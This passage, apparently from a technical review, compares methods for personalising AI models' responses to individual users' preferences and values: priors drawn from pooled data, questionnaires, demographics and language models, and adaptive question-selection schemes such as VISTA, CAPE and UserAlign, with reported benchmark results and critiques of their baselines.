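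| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | Pooled model | PAL | VPL | LoRe | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 9 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 88.6 | VRF: 95.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 56.7 | 61.0 | VRF: 62.4 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 68.8 | MRM: 69.5 |
| PRISM | about 10 | 60.2 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 59.7 | VRF: 61.6 |
| PRISM | half of each user's data | 64.2 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 63.1 | MRM: 64.9 |

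The pooled model also learned from other users' choices but uses nothing from the new user, so it is the right baseline for measuring how much her own comparisons help. It is hard to beat. The three older methods beat it in only 4 of 15 cases, always by less than a point. On human data, the new methods beat it by 0.7 to 2 points, with each result coming from the paper that introduced the method. Personalisation would look far better against a baseline without pooled training. On PRISM, the existing reward model that MRM builds on scored 59.5%. MRM scored 5.4 points higher, but pooled training accounts for 4.7 of those points.

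*One Adapts to Any* also reports a higher PRISM figure for MRM, 65.2%, but that version uses features from a newer reward model than the baselines do. The table gives the figure for the version that uses the same features as the baselines.

The large gain on Personal-LLM is weaker evidence about real people. Each simulated user scores responses by a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the structure that a shared basis assumes. In the version shown, nearly every user follows just one of the ten. Each comparison is also between a user's favourite and least favourite of eight responses, which makes the choices easy to predict.

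Some experiments varied the number of choices from each new user:

| Dataset | New users | Choices per user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 60 people | 5, 10, 25, 50 | Personal weights 1.2 points below the shared weights at 5, and never above them |
| PRISM | 623 people | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | VRF's lead over PAL largest at 1, at 1.9 points |
| ELIP | 8 simulated | 8, 16, 32, 50 | FaST's accuracy held down to 16 |
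| DnD | 10 simulated | 8, 16, 32, 64 | FaST ahead of the fine-tuned reward model throughout |

VRF's lead over PAL is largest after a single comparison, when a prior should help most. But PAL may have been worse than the pooled model at that point. The other PRISM results suggest that a bigger model would not change much. When Lee and colleagues replaced their 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one, accuracy for new users rose by about half a point.

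VRF improved the calibration of its predictions more than their accuracy. On PRISM, the average difference between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Better-calibrated probabilities would help a system decide when to ask another question. Some of the improvement may not come from modelling individual users, since shrinking a pooled model's scores can also make it less overconfident.

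### Values, length or style

If learned directions corresponded to values, a developer could transfer a user's weights from one subject to another. Eldagla and colleagues examined this with the split described earlier, between a population average w̄ and a personal deviation δ_u:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V(w̄ + δ_u)

They applied it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a set of preferences collected in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each. Setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Users with more than 200 comparisons gained nothing from personal weights either, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

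The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data for two groups of users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences between users may be weaker, or the frozen reward model's 4,096 numbers may not represent them in a usable form. The responses in PRISM may also rarely differ in the values they express. If both answers give the father and the career equal attention, the woman's choice can't show which she puts first.

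The population direction, Vw̄, improved predictions, so Eldagla and colleagues looked at what it contained. Always choosing the response with more words was right on 50.8% of 66,540 comparisons, which rules out a shared taste for long answers. People with opposite tastes in length could still cancel out in the average.

They then compared the population direction with 11 named concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed in that concept, and the average difference between their embeddings gave the concept's direction. After they removed what the original reward model already contained, the population direction still matched five of the concepts better than random directions did. These were confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, which are mostly qualities of style.

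The matches were weak, with cosines of about 0.03 to 0.08, and they depended on which language model wrote the examples. When two models wrote examples of the same six concepts, the average cosine between the resulting directions was 0.67, and for repetition the directions were partly opposed. The list included a concept called "values", but its direction was almost identical to the one for safety, with a cosine of 0.98, so the test was too coarse to separate caring from achievement.

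Lee and colleagues' bases also look more like styles than values. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 examples of choices by the users closest to each basis and asked it what drove them. Its labels included "conversational and natural" and "direct and structured". Another, "empathetic and principled", is closer to a value, but a label based on ten comparisons may not describe everything the basis rewards. Weights on such bases could help an assistant choose its tone for the woman with the job offer, but there is little reason to expect them to show how much she cares about her father.

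### Users unlike the earlier ones

All the tests on new PRISM users split the participants at random, so the new users came from the same population as the earlier ones. The results don't show how well the methods work for someone from a group missing from the training data. In LoRe and PAL, such a user's weights can only combine components learned from earlier users' choices.

*One Adapts to Any* tries to help people whom the average neglects. In training, it multiplies the loss for each user by

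1 / (1 + e^−((L_u − τ)/γ))

L_u is the user's loss after adaptation, τ is a threshold and γ is a smoothing constant. The weighting makes users count for more when the system predicts their choices badly. Among new PRISM users, accuracy for the worst-served tenth was 37.9% with this weighting and 37.2% without it.

These figures are hard to interpret, because a group selected for its low scores will score low even if everyone is equally predictable. Suppose the true accuracy is 65% for every user, and each has nine test comparisons, about the number in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM. By chance alone, the worst tenth would score 37%. The low scores of the worst-served users may therefore be mostly due to chance, and not to anything unusual about those users. To find out, a researcher could identify the worst-served users on one set of comparisons and measure accuracy for the same users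 on another.

*FaST* reports a more encouraging case, though its user is fictional. Grog, an aggressive half-orc barbarian, disliked most of the actions that GPT-4o had written for him to choose from. On a 5-point scale of how well actions suited the character, his own choices scored only 2.87, while actions written by the personalised model scored 3.30. The system could infer what he wanted from which poor option he preferred, and it didn't use earlier users' preferences, which might have pulled its estimate towards the average. A system that does use them would need a harder test than a random split, such as training on PRISM participants from all regions but one and testing on the remaining one.

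## Priors from questionnaires, demographics and language models

Learning a prior from other users requires a record of their choices on similar questions, which the developer of a new kind of assistant doesn't have. The developer can instead give each user a questionnaire, use demographic facts such as age and politics, or draw on what a language model has learned about how people choose.

### From value scores to expected choices

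To use a value profile as a prior, the developer has to turn scores on values into expectations about choices. Let w again be a user's weight on family over career, with a variance of 0.25 across users. Suppose the gap between a user's scores for caring and achievement has a correlation of ρ with w. Knowing her scores then moves the centre of the prior towards her true weight and reduces its variance to

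0.25 × (1 − ρ²)

One near-even comparison adds 0.25 to the precision, so her scores replace 16ρ² / (1 − ρ²) comparisons.

| Correlation ρ | Variance left | Comparisons replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.228 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.128 | 15.4 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a questionnaire that takes several minutes replaces fewer than two comparisons about family and career, but it also covers the other values. Its 19 centred scores contain at most 18 independent trade-offs, so it could replace up to about 28 comparisons in total if each comparison informs only one trade-off. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle overlap.

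### Values and everyday behaviour

People's values often predict their behaviour only weakly. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition relate strongly to the behaviours that express them. The relation is moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Benevolence includes caring for one's own circle, so both values that conflict in the job example are in the weakest group.

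Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms may explain the differences. If everyone expects a daughter to visit her sick father, most daughters will visit, whatever their values. Norms may matter less when someone asks a chatbot for advice in private, and her values would then predict her choices better. However, these studies looked at common, recurring behaviours, not choices between pieces of advice.

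van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Why general moral values do not predict specific moral behavior*, found only very weak associations between general moral values and daily behaviour, including following Covid-19 rules. Values specific to the context predicted behaviour somewhat better. The participants reported their own behaviour, and the work addresses Moral Foundations Theory, according to TU Delft's *A general 'moral compass' is not a good predictor of behaviour*, so it is not a direct test of Schwartz's values.

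One reply is that an average correlation hides differences between people. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues accept that the links between values and behaviour are usually weak to moderate, but propose that they are stronger among people who consider the value more important. They tested this in a large, varied sample by estimating separate correlations at different levels of importance. If they are right, a high score for caring justifies a narrower prior than a middling score does.

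*Values and behavior*, a test of Schwartz's refined theory in Russia, supports the theory's circular arrangement of values. Of the 19 values, 18 correlated more positively with the behaviour chosen in advance to express them than with any other behaviour, and all 19 correlated negatively with behaviours that express opposing values. A prior that covers several values relies on this structure. But a value can still predict its own behaviour poorly, even if it correlates more with that behaviour than with any other.

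### Written profiles

If context-specific values predict better, a profile written for the task should do better than a general one. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested such profiles in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and listed values or beliefs that might explain them. Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on different raters from the same dataset, then predicted the person's other ratings from that list.

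The table gives the percentage of ratings predicted correctly. The last column shows how much the profile kept of the useful information in a person's past ratings. Useful information here means the reduction in log-loss compared with knowing nothing about the person.

| Dataset | No information | All demographics | Written profile | Up to 32 past ratings | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
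| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76% |
| DICES (toxic conversations) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 (up to 16) | 71% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 59.2 | none available | 77.3 | 77.9 | 94% |

The 94% figure is weak evidence about people, because each "rater" in ValuePrism is a single value, right or duty. For human raters, the profiles kept 71% to 76%. On OpinionQA, a profile was about as informative as eight of the person's ratings pasted into the prompt. On the other two human datasets, it was more informative than four ratings but less informative than eight.

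These profiles did not save any answers, because the language model needed the person's ratings to write them. A profile written by the user would save answers if it were equally accurate. On ValuePrism, giving the model the actual value reduced log-loss by 0.358, compared with 0.305 for 32 examples, which suggests that stating a value can work better than inferring it. Real people hold many values at once, so one sentence would tell the model less about them.

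The second model had also learned from other people's ratings on the same task. Versions without this training did worse, so a developer with no earlier users should expect smaller gains. Results also depended on which model wrote the profiles. On DICES, profiles written by Gemma 2 models led to slightly worse predictions than no information at all. On PRISM, Gemini's profiles raised accuracy from 56.6% to 60.4%, but the differences on that dataset are barely larger than the variation between runs.

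Many of the value profiles describe attitudes to the task rather than values. On DICES, they include phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity", which would be little use for answering the woman's question about her father. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several sets of values can explain the same ratings, and that the model may pick one of them arbitrarily.

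### Demographics

Demographic facts reduced log-loss more than a profile did on OpinionQA (0.128 against 0.117), but barely helped on the other two human datasets, hate speech (0.003 against 0.060) and DICES (0.002 against 0.074). A single past rating reduced log-loss by 0.016 on hate speech and 0.025 on DICES, more than all the demographic facts together (18 for hate speech and five for DICES).

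Political ideology accounts for much of the OpinionQA result. On its own, it reduced log-loss by 0.091, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 each for sex, income and education. Asking people for their ideology before predicting their political opinions is close to asking for the opinions themselves. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments on personal dilemmas, adding demographics, including politics, to the prompt made almost no difference.

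Even when groups differ strongly, a group's average can mislead about an individual. Suppose one group's average weight on family over career is 0.3 and another's is −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each. Group membership then explains 36% of the variation between people, and knowing a person's group replaces nine comparisons. Yet 23% of the first group have a negative weight, so the group's average has the wrong sign for them.

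A few of the user's choices can correct this error if the system uses the group as a prior and keeps the spread of 0.4. If the developer only writes "a 35-year-old woman" in the prompt, nothing limits how heavily the model relies on that description, and it may predict that a daughter will want to stay with her father.

The most predictive groups may also not be demographic. Sorensen and colleagues assigned each rater to whichever of a few profiles best predicted that rater's ratings. On DICES, using two such groups reduced log-loss by 0.064, compared with 0.002 for the rater's country, the most informative demographic fact. With four groups, the demographic mix was similar in each. On OpinionQA, however, the profiles largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the model that wrote them was not given anyone's politics.

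Language models can also give demographics too much weight. Arcanjo and colleagues asked a model to estimate how bank customers would choose between credit cards, with and without their age, gender and income. Including these facts lowered its accuracy from 65.9% to 62.7%. The same facts hardly changed the accuracy of a statistical model fitted to other customers, which went from 74.1% to 74.5%. The facts seem to have carried little information, but the language model still changed its estimates in response to them.

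More specific facts helped. For trips in London, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 61.9% when the model's input also included, among other things, whether the traveller had a driving licence, a car in the household or free public transport. These facts limit what a person can do or change what it costs. For the woman with the job offer, the equivalent might be whether her father has anyone else to look after him.

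### Asking a language model for trade-offs

The credit-card and London results come from tests of Agentic-Priors, the method Arcanjo and colleagues developed for when no choice data exist. It avoids asking a language model for utility weights, which have no natural unit. Instead, it asks about trade-offs in money, and works as follows:

1. The prompt describes the choice and, if available, the user. One example is a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes second class on Swiss railways and pays her own fare.
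2. The language model estimates what she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay for one form of transport over another at equal time and cost.
3. The system converts these amounts into weights. It uses them as the centre of a normal prior, with a variance of 1 for every weight.
4. Each choice she makes updates the prior by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the model estimates that she would pay 30 francs to save an hour. A journey that takes an hour less but costs 10 francs more is then worth a net 20 francs more to her. The method scales the weights so that one standard deviation in cost changes the score by 1. If that standard deviation is 20 francs, the two journeys' scores differ by 1, and weights at the centre of the prior give a 73% chance that she takes the faster journey.

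Arcanjo and colleagues tested 100 people from each of seven datasets and used Qwen3 32B to supply the estimates. The table gives accuracy before the system has seen any of the person's choices. The last two columns show how many other people a developer would need to survey for a prior fitted to those people's choices to do better than Agentic-Priors.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors | Fitted to all other users | Users replaced, by log-loss | Users replaced, by accuracy |
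|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss journeys | 25.8 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 18 | under 6 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 7 | under 2 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 6 | 3 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 41.1 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 18 | under 3 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 12 | 4 |

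Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are slightly inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the Swiss and London data. Agentic-Priors beat random guessing by 37 points on the London trips.

The saving can be very small when measured in the user's own answers. On three datasets, London trips, electric cars and beer, one observed choice closed the gap in accuracy, even though the gap on the London trips had been 40 points. People tend to travel the same way each time, which may be why one trip was so informative. On Swiss journeys, US cars and credit cards, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained after the last choice that every user made.

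The prior also replaces only a small survey. It replaces about 6 to 40 respondents when judged by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes. It replaces at most about six when judged by accuracy, except on the beer data. On the Chinese car data, its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's (1.150 against 1.100), although the difference was not statistically significant. It still replaces six respondents there because priors fitted to fewer than six were badly overconfident.

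Most of the benefit came from the model's general knowledge of the choice. Measured by log-loss, the prior without any facts about the user replaced about as many surveyed people as the prior with them on five of the seven datasets. Such a prior is the same for everyone, so it can improve the first answer a user gets without personalising it.

The language model's stated ranges were too narrow to use as the width of the prior. On the Swiss data, using them unchanged gave higher starting accuracy than a fixed variance (66.5% against 62.5%), but six choices reduced log-loss only from 0.883 to 0.842, whereas with the fixed variance it fell from 0.853 to 0.624. Widening the ranges 16-fold raised the starting log-loss to 0.975.

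Seven other open-weight models gave broadly similar accuracy on the datasets where Arcanjo and colleagues tried them. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, which gave implausibly large monetary amounts and had a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior on two datasets. A developer with no choice data would have to catch such an error by checking whether the amounts looked reasonable.

Given the same facts about the user, asking the model to predict choices directly was never significantly more accurate than building a prior from its estimates, and was up to 18 points less accurate. On four datasets, direct prediction fell further behind as more of the user's past choices were added to the prompt.

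All seven datasets concern consumer and transport choices, not moral ones, and in six of them the trade-offs can be expressed in money. Moral choices, such as whether to spend time with a sick father, are harder to price. The developer could instead ask a model to rate desirability from −100 to 100, as Arcanjo and colleagues did for credit cards, but its answers may be less accurate for moral trade-offs than for fares. In the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, language models given none of a person's decisions did far worse than a decision tree fitted to everyone's pooled decisions, so a survey could describe the average person much better than the models did.

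### AutoElicit

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024), the other language-model method in the table, prompts a language model directly for the weights of a linear model. It describes the prediction task in 100 different wordings, and for each one the language model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. The prior is a mixture of the 100 resulting normal distributions and is the same for everyone.

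Capstick and colleagues designed AutoElicit for tasks where labels are scarce. In a study of people with dementia, they used home sensor readings to predict urinary tract infections. With a prior from AutoElicit, a model trained on about 15 labels matched the best accuracy it reached with an uninformative prior, 220 days earlier in the study. The data were private, so the language model could not have memorised them. Experts can also adjust the priors by stating what they know in ordinary sentences, for example that people with an infection wake more often at night.

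AutoElicit was less reliable for people's choices. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests, it was significantly more accurate than Agentic-Priors on Swiss journeys but significantly less accurate on London trips, electric cars and beer. Its predictions for electric cars were confident but wrong, with a log-loss of 1.276, compared with 0.697 for the uninformed prior.

Part of the difference may arise because AutoElicit's code does not prompt the model for intercepts, which in these tasks include a traveller's basic liking for driving or walking. That would explain why AutoElicit barely beat the uninformed prior on the London trips. Arcanjo and colleagues also had to write their own prompt to adapt AutoElicit to choices, and its developers might have written a better one.

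### Letting users correct the inferences

A user can also help set the prior by checking what the system has inferred about her. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this on everyday moral dilemmas, which are more relevant to values than the consumer datasets.

The researchers first used a language model to find ten dimensions on which the options differ, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The model generated reasons for choosing each option, grouped the reasons into dimensions, and identified which options scored higher on each. The researchers then found a direction for each dimension in the 4,096 numbers that represent an option, without using anyone's choices in this or the earlier steps.

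Each participant made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what it implied and could keep or remove each one. If the woman with the job offer chose an answer that was both family-minded and gently worded, she could keep a statement about family and remove one about tone.

The system averages the values of the statements she keeps, counting removed ones as zero. If it shows her four statements about social harmony, worth 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6, and she keeps only the first two, the average is 0.3. These averages, after rescaling, form a vector θ̄, and the system fits her weights θ by minimising

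comparison loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Together, the two penalties are equivalent to a normal prior with precision λ + μ for each weight and mean μθ̄ / (λ + μ), so a larger μ gives her corrections more influence. Other participants could set each statement to one of five levels instead of keeping or removing it.

The study had 450 participants in a test on moral dilemmas and 449 in a parallel test on films. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on held-out choices.

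| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions therefore helped more than the corrections did. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but on the dilemmas the named ones also beat the ten directions along which the options varied most. On the films the two were equally accurate, so making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy.

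Feedback helped most when the system had seen few choices, and its benefit faded as choices accumulated, as expected of a prior. But it also required each participant to check 60 statements over 20 choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the methods after the same number of choices rather than the same amount of time, and participants might have done better to use some of the time taken by checking statements to make more choices.

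Participants' approval of a summary was not a reliable guide to its accuracy. In both tests, they preferred the summaries of their preferences that used their feedback, even though keeping and removing statements did not improve predictions in the film test. Summaries of moral values could be even harder to judge, because many people would like to be told that they value integrity.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also gave the corrections too much weight at first. They ran the experiment with μ at 2, but when they later chose μ by testing on held-out participants, the best values were usually between 0.01 and 1. The accuracy figures above use these later values, and the researchers advise running a small pilot to choose μ for each new subject. A developer would therefore still need some choices from other people before relying on users' corrections.

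## Choosing which questions to ask and when to stop

A prior leaves some uncertainty that only the user can resolve, and every question takes some of her time. A system can use the prior to estimate how much each question would reduce that uncertainty. It can then ask the most useful ones first and stop when the rest would add little.

### Expected information gain

The calculation needs a measure of uncertainty. Entropy, written H, is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of a question is

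EIG = H(z) − E_a[H(z | a)]

Here z is the user's value profile and a is her answer. The formula is the entropy of z before the question minus its average entropy afterwards, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose 70% of users put family first and 30% put career first, as in the job example. The entropy is then 0.88 bits. The system can ask the woman whether she would cancel a holiday to look after a sick relative, or whether she would turn down a promotion that meant moving away from her relatives.

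| | Cancel a holiday | Turn down a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Family-first users who answer yes | 95% | 80% |
| Career-first users who answer yes | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of family first after a yes | 73% | 90% |
| Probability of family first after a no | 37% | 37% |
| Expected information gain | 0.04 bits | 0.24 bits |

Answering no to either question has the same effect on the estimate. But 38% of users would answer no to turning down the promotion, while fewer than 10% would answer no to cancelling the holiday, so the answer to the holiday question is usually the one the system predicted.

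The gain also depends on how confident the prior is. If the system starts out 95% sure that the woman puts family first, the promotion question is worth only 0.06 bits, so the system has little reason to ask it. This saves a question if the prior is right, but it also makes the system least likely to question the people it is most confidently wrong about.

### Information that affects the answer

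A question can reveal a lot about someone's values without helping to advise her. Suppose half of all users rank protection of nature high, and a question about it identifies them correctly 90% of the time. That question provides 0.53 bits of information, more than twice as much as the promotion question. But if regard for nature is unrelated to how people weigh family against career, the answer doesn't help with the job offer.

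Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, therefore score questions by expected predictive information gain (EPIG). This measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's answers to a chosen set of target questions:

EPIG = average over targets of {H(a\*) − E_a[H(a\* | a)]}

Here a\* is her answer to a target question, which in this example asks her to choose between advice that starts with her father and advice that starts with the career. As before, family-first users pick the father-first advice 88% of the time and career-first users pick it 12% of the time. The promotion question then scores 0.12 bits, the holiday question 0.02 and the nature question 0.

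The developer has to choose the targets in advance, which is easy for a careers service but hard for a general assistant, because the assistant may later need to know how the user values something else, such as nature.

### CAPE and the value of choosing questions

Bose and colleagues apply these ideas in CAPE, their method for predicting a user's preferences about explanations. It learns offline from other people's complete preference profiles. For each preference, it fits a small Bayesian regression that predicts a user's answer from their answers about the other preferences. The regressions have about 12,000 parameters in total.

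CAPE asks a new user about one preference at a time and updates its predictions for all the others after each answer. It may ask about formal definitions next if the user rejects a conversational tone, or about humour if she welcomes it. One rule for choosing questions, information gain, picks the question whose answer should most reduce the total variance of the remaining predictions. Another picks the preference with the least certain prediction. Bose and colleagues used validation data to select a rule for each subject, and information gain performed best in only one of the four.

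The tests of CAPE covered medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. A typical user cared about only two to four of the 15 preferences CAPE could ask about. After five questions, CAPE passed its predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which wrote the answer. In the table, 0 is the score of an answer written without information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written from the user's true profile.

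| Method | Questions | Medicine | Maths | Social | Commonsense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population's average preferences | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The reinforcement-learning system was Llama 3.1 8B, trained to ask questions and rewarded only for the quality of the final answer. With such sparse feedback, it largely learned fixed lists of questions. On the maths problems, it asked every user the same questions, whatever they answered. CAPE, by contrast, changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time when two users gave different answers.

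CAPE outscores reinforcement learning by 12.3 points on average, but using the population average without asking any questions already gives a 7.0-point lead. More than half of CAPE's advantage therefore comes from knowing what people usually want, and its five questions add the remaining 5.3 points.

CAPE needed 2.5 times fewer questions than reinforcement learning to perform as well in maths, 7 times fewer in medicine and over 15 times fewer in the other two subjects, where reinforcement learning still did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But reinforcement learning also did worse than the population average in those two subjects, so the ratios mostly reflect how weak it was.

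Choosing the questions carefully made very little difference. When CAPE asked questions at random but kept its learned correlations, its responses scored only 0.01 lower on a scale of 1 to 5 in every subject, which is within the variation between runs. On the maths problems, random questions did slightly better than two of the four selection rules. In another test, five chosen questions worked as well as six random ones. Removing the correlations lowered scores far more. They stayed near the population average however many questions CAPE asked, because each answer from the user gave information about only one preference.

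One reason may be that five questions already cover a third of the 15 preferences, so selection could matter more with a longer list. The simulated users also answered briefly and consistently from fixed profiles, and Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences. The results concern the style of an explanation, where a wrong guess harms the user less than a wrong guess about her priorities.

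### VISTA: from survey answers to a steering vector

VISTA works with values more directly. Xu and colleagues trained it on World Values Survey responses from 5,652 people in the US and the UK, who had each answered about 130 of 226 questions. The researchers rewrote each possible answer as a first-person statement, such as "religion is important in my life".

The system has three parts:

1. An encoder reads the statements a user has chosen and outputs a normal distribution over 32 numbers, her latent profile. It extends variational preference learning, with the mirrored-user training that guards against posterior collapse.
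2. A hypernetwork turns the centre of that distribution into a steering vector, which the system adds to the activations of a frozen Llama 3 8B at layer 10.
3. A selection rule draws 64 possible profiles from the distribution, estimates how each would answer the remaining questions, and asks the question with the highest EPIG.

The system stops asking questions when the best remaining EPIG falls below a set fraction of its starting value. If the first question had an EPIG of 0.12 bits and the fraction is 10%, the system stops once every remaining question has an EPIG of less than 0.012 bits. Xu and colleagues chose the fraction using a separate group of respondents. Because the threshold is relative, the system can keep asking questions that may not be worth asking when even the best opening question reveals almost nothing.

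The comparison method was a standard adaptive test, like those used in examinations. It places each person on a single scale, selects the question that best narrows down her position, and stops when the standard error of that estimate falls below 0.30. The gain in the table is the improvement in predicting a person's other answers, as a share of the improvement from using her full history.

| Dataset | Questions available | VISTA stops after | Gain kept | Standard test stops after | Gain kept |
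|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 131 | 8.1 | 93.5% | 6.7 | 31.2% |
| PrimeX | 33 | 8.4 | 62.5% | 9.6 to 10 | 58.3% |

On the World Values Survey, VISTA achieved 43.5% of the full gain with one question and 70.1% with two. Asking ten questions brought no clear improvement over stopping at about eight. The standard test achieved at most 42.2% of the full gain with the best of five stopping thresholds, though an appendix gives the maximum as 34.8%. That test uses a single scale, which suits an ability such as arithmetic but can't separate someone's religious views from her economic ones. An adaptive test with several scales would have been a stronger baseline.

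PrimeX records 858 Americans' opinions and general beliefs about the world. VISTA asked about eight questions there too, but kept much less of the gain because eight answers predicted the rest less well than on the World Values Survey. Its small lead over the standard test was not statistically significant. The standard test used nearly all of its ten-question limit because its error never fell far enough for it to stop. Comparing 6% of one questionnaire with 25% of the other is misleading, since most of that difference comes from the questionnaires' lengths.

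These percentages are also shares of small gains. In the main World Values Survey experiment, the steered model predicted 64.9% of answers correctly when given a person's full history, only 1.6 percentage points more than when given the average respondent's profile.

### What the latent profile adds to a prompt

Xu and colleagues also gave Llama each user's answers in the prompt, so that both methods had the same evidence. The table shows the percentage of held-out answers predicted correctly. It also includes the value model alone, which scores statements without Llama. The users in Food2D are simulated, and the randomness in their choices limits accuracy to about 66%.

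| Dataset | Steered Llama | Answers in the prompt | Value model alone | Value model, average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 64.9 | 62.3 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| PrimeX | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Food2D | 61.4 | 51.9 | 62.5 | 49.7 |

Steering clearly beat the prompt on the simulated users and was 2.6 points better on the World Values Survey. The methods tied on PrimeX and on survey questions that divided the respondents. Steering also doesn't need a longer prompt.

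The larger problem, shown in the last two columns, is that much of what the encoder learned about people did not reach the language model, at least for survey questions. On the World Values Survey, the small value model was 14 points more accurate than the Llama model it steered. Even its predictions for an average user were more accurate than the steered model's predictions for the right user. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may also make poor use of 130 statements in a prompt, so a current model might do better with the same prompt.

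On PrimeX, steering raised accuracy by 11.2 points, to 24.4%, when a user held a minority view. It lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when the user agreed with the majority, because it sometimes changed an answer that Llama already had right. Minority views made up 38% of the answers, so the net gain was 2.0 points. Including the answers in the prompt made both effects larger, with a gain of 15.4 points on minority views and a loss of 7.8 on majority views. On the World Values Survey, VISTA's loss on majority views was only 0.3 points and could be due to chance.

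One possible cause is that every steering vector has the same length. The system steers the model as strongly after one answer as after 130, even though it has much less information about the user after one. Xu and colleagues suggest scaling the steering strength by how certain the profile is, and asking more questions of people whose answers fit the population's usual pattern poorly. The extra questions would help with the overconfident prior described above.

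The profile seems to contain information about the user's values. On the World Values Survey, the steering vectors differ mainly along a direction from secular views to religious and traditional ones, whereas the directions learned from PRISM choices looked mostly like style. This difference probably comes from the questions, since survey answers about religion and ethics reveal little about someone's taste in formatting.

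For written opinions, the hypernetwork outputs 16 artificial tokens instead of a steering vector. On PrimeX, a language-model judge found that text generated with these tokens took the user's side 1.2 points more often than text written for the average user. Models prompted with the user's beliefs recited them 77.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for VISTA. Xu and colleagues tested question selection only on multiple-choice answers, so it is unknown whether eight questions are enough for personalised writing.

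### Asking about one answer at a time

A system that only has to choose between pieces of advice may not need a full profile. Suppose the woman says she would turn down the promotion, which raises the probability that she puts family first to 90%. Another equally revealing question would provide 0.10 bits of information on average. But even if her answer pointed towards career, the probability would only fall back to 70%, and the assistant would still start its advice with her father.

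UserAlign stops on similar grounds. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, give the method a fixed pool of responses to one request and have it look for the user's favourite. Each response has a list of features φ, and the user has unknown weights θ. If she prefers A to B, then

θ · (φ_A − φ_B) ≥ 0

UserAlign discards every θ that breaks this rule. It then compares its current best response with the challenger that scores furthest above it under any remaining θ. It stops when no challenger scores more than a threshold ε above the current best under any remaining θ.

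The table shows results for two kinds of request, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the users. Requests for meal ideas had pools of 20 texts, and requests for images, such as a videogame hero, had pools of 40. The win rate is how often the user prefers the selected response to the model's default one.

| Threshold ε | Questions, meals | Win rate, meals | Questions, images | Win rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
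| Random response | 0 | 54% | 0 | 41% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 85% | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 100% | 34.1 | 86% |
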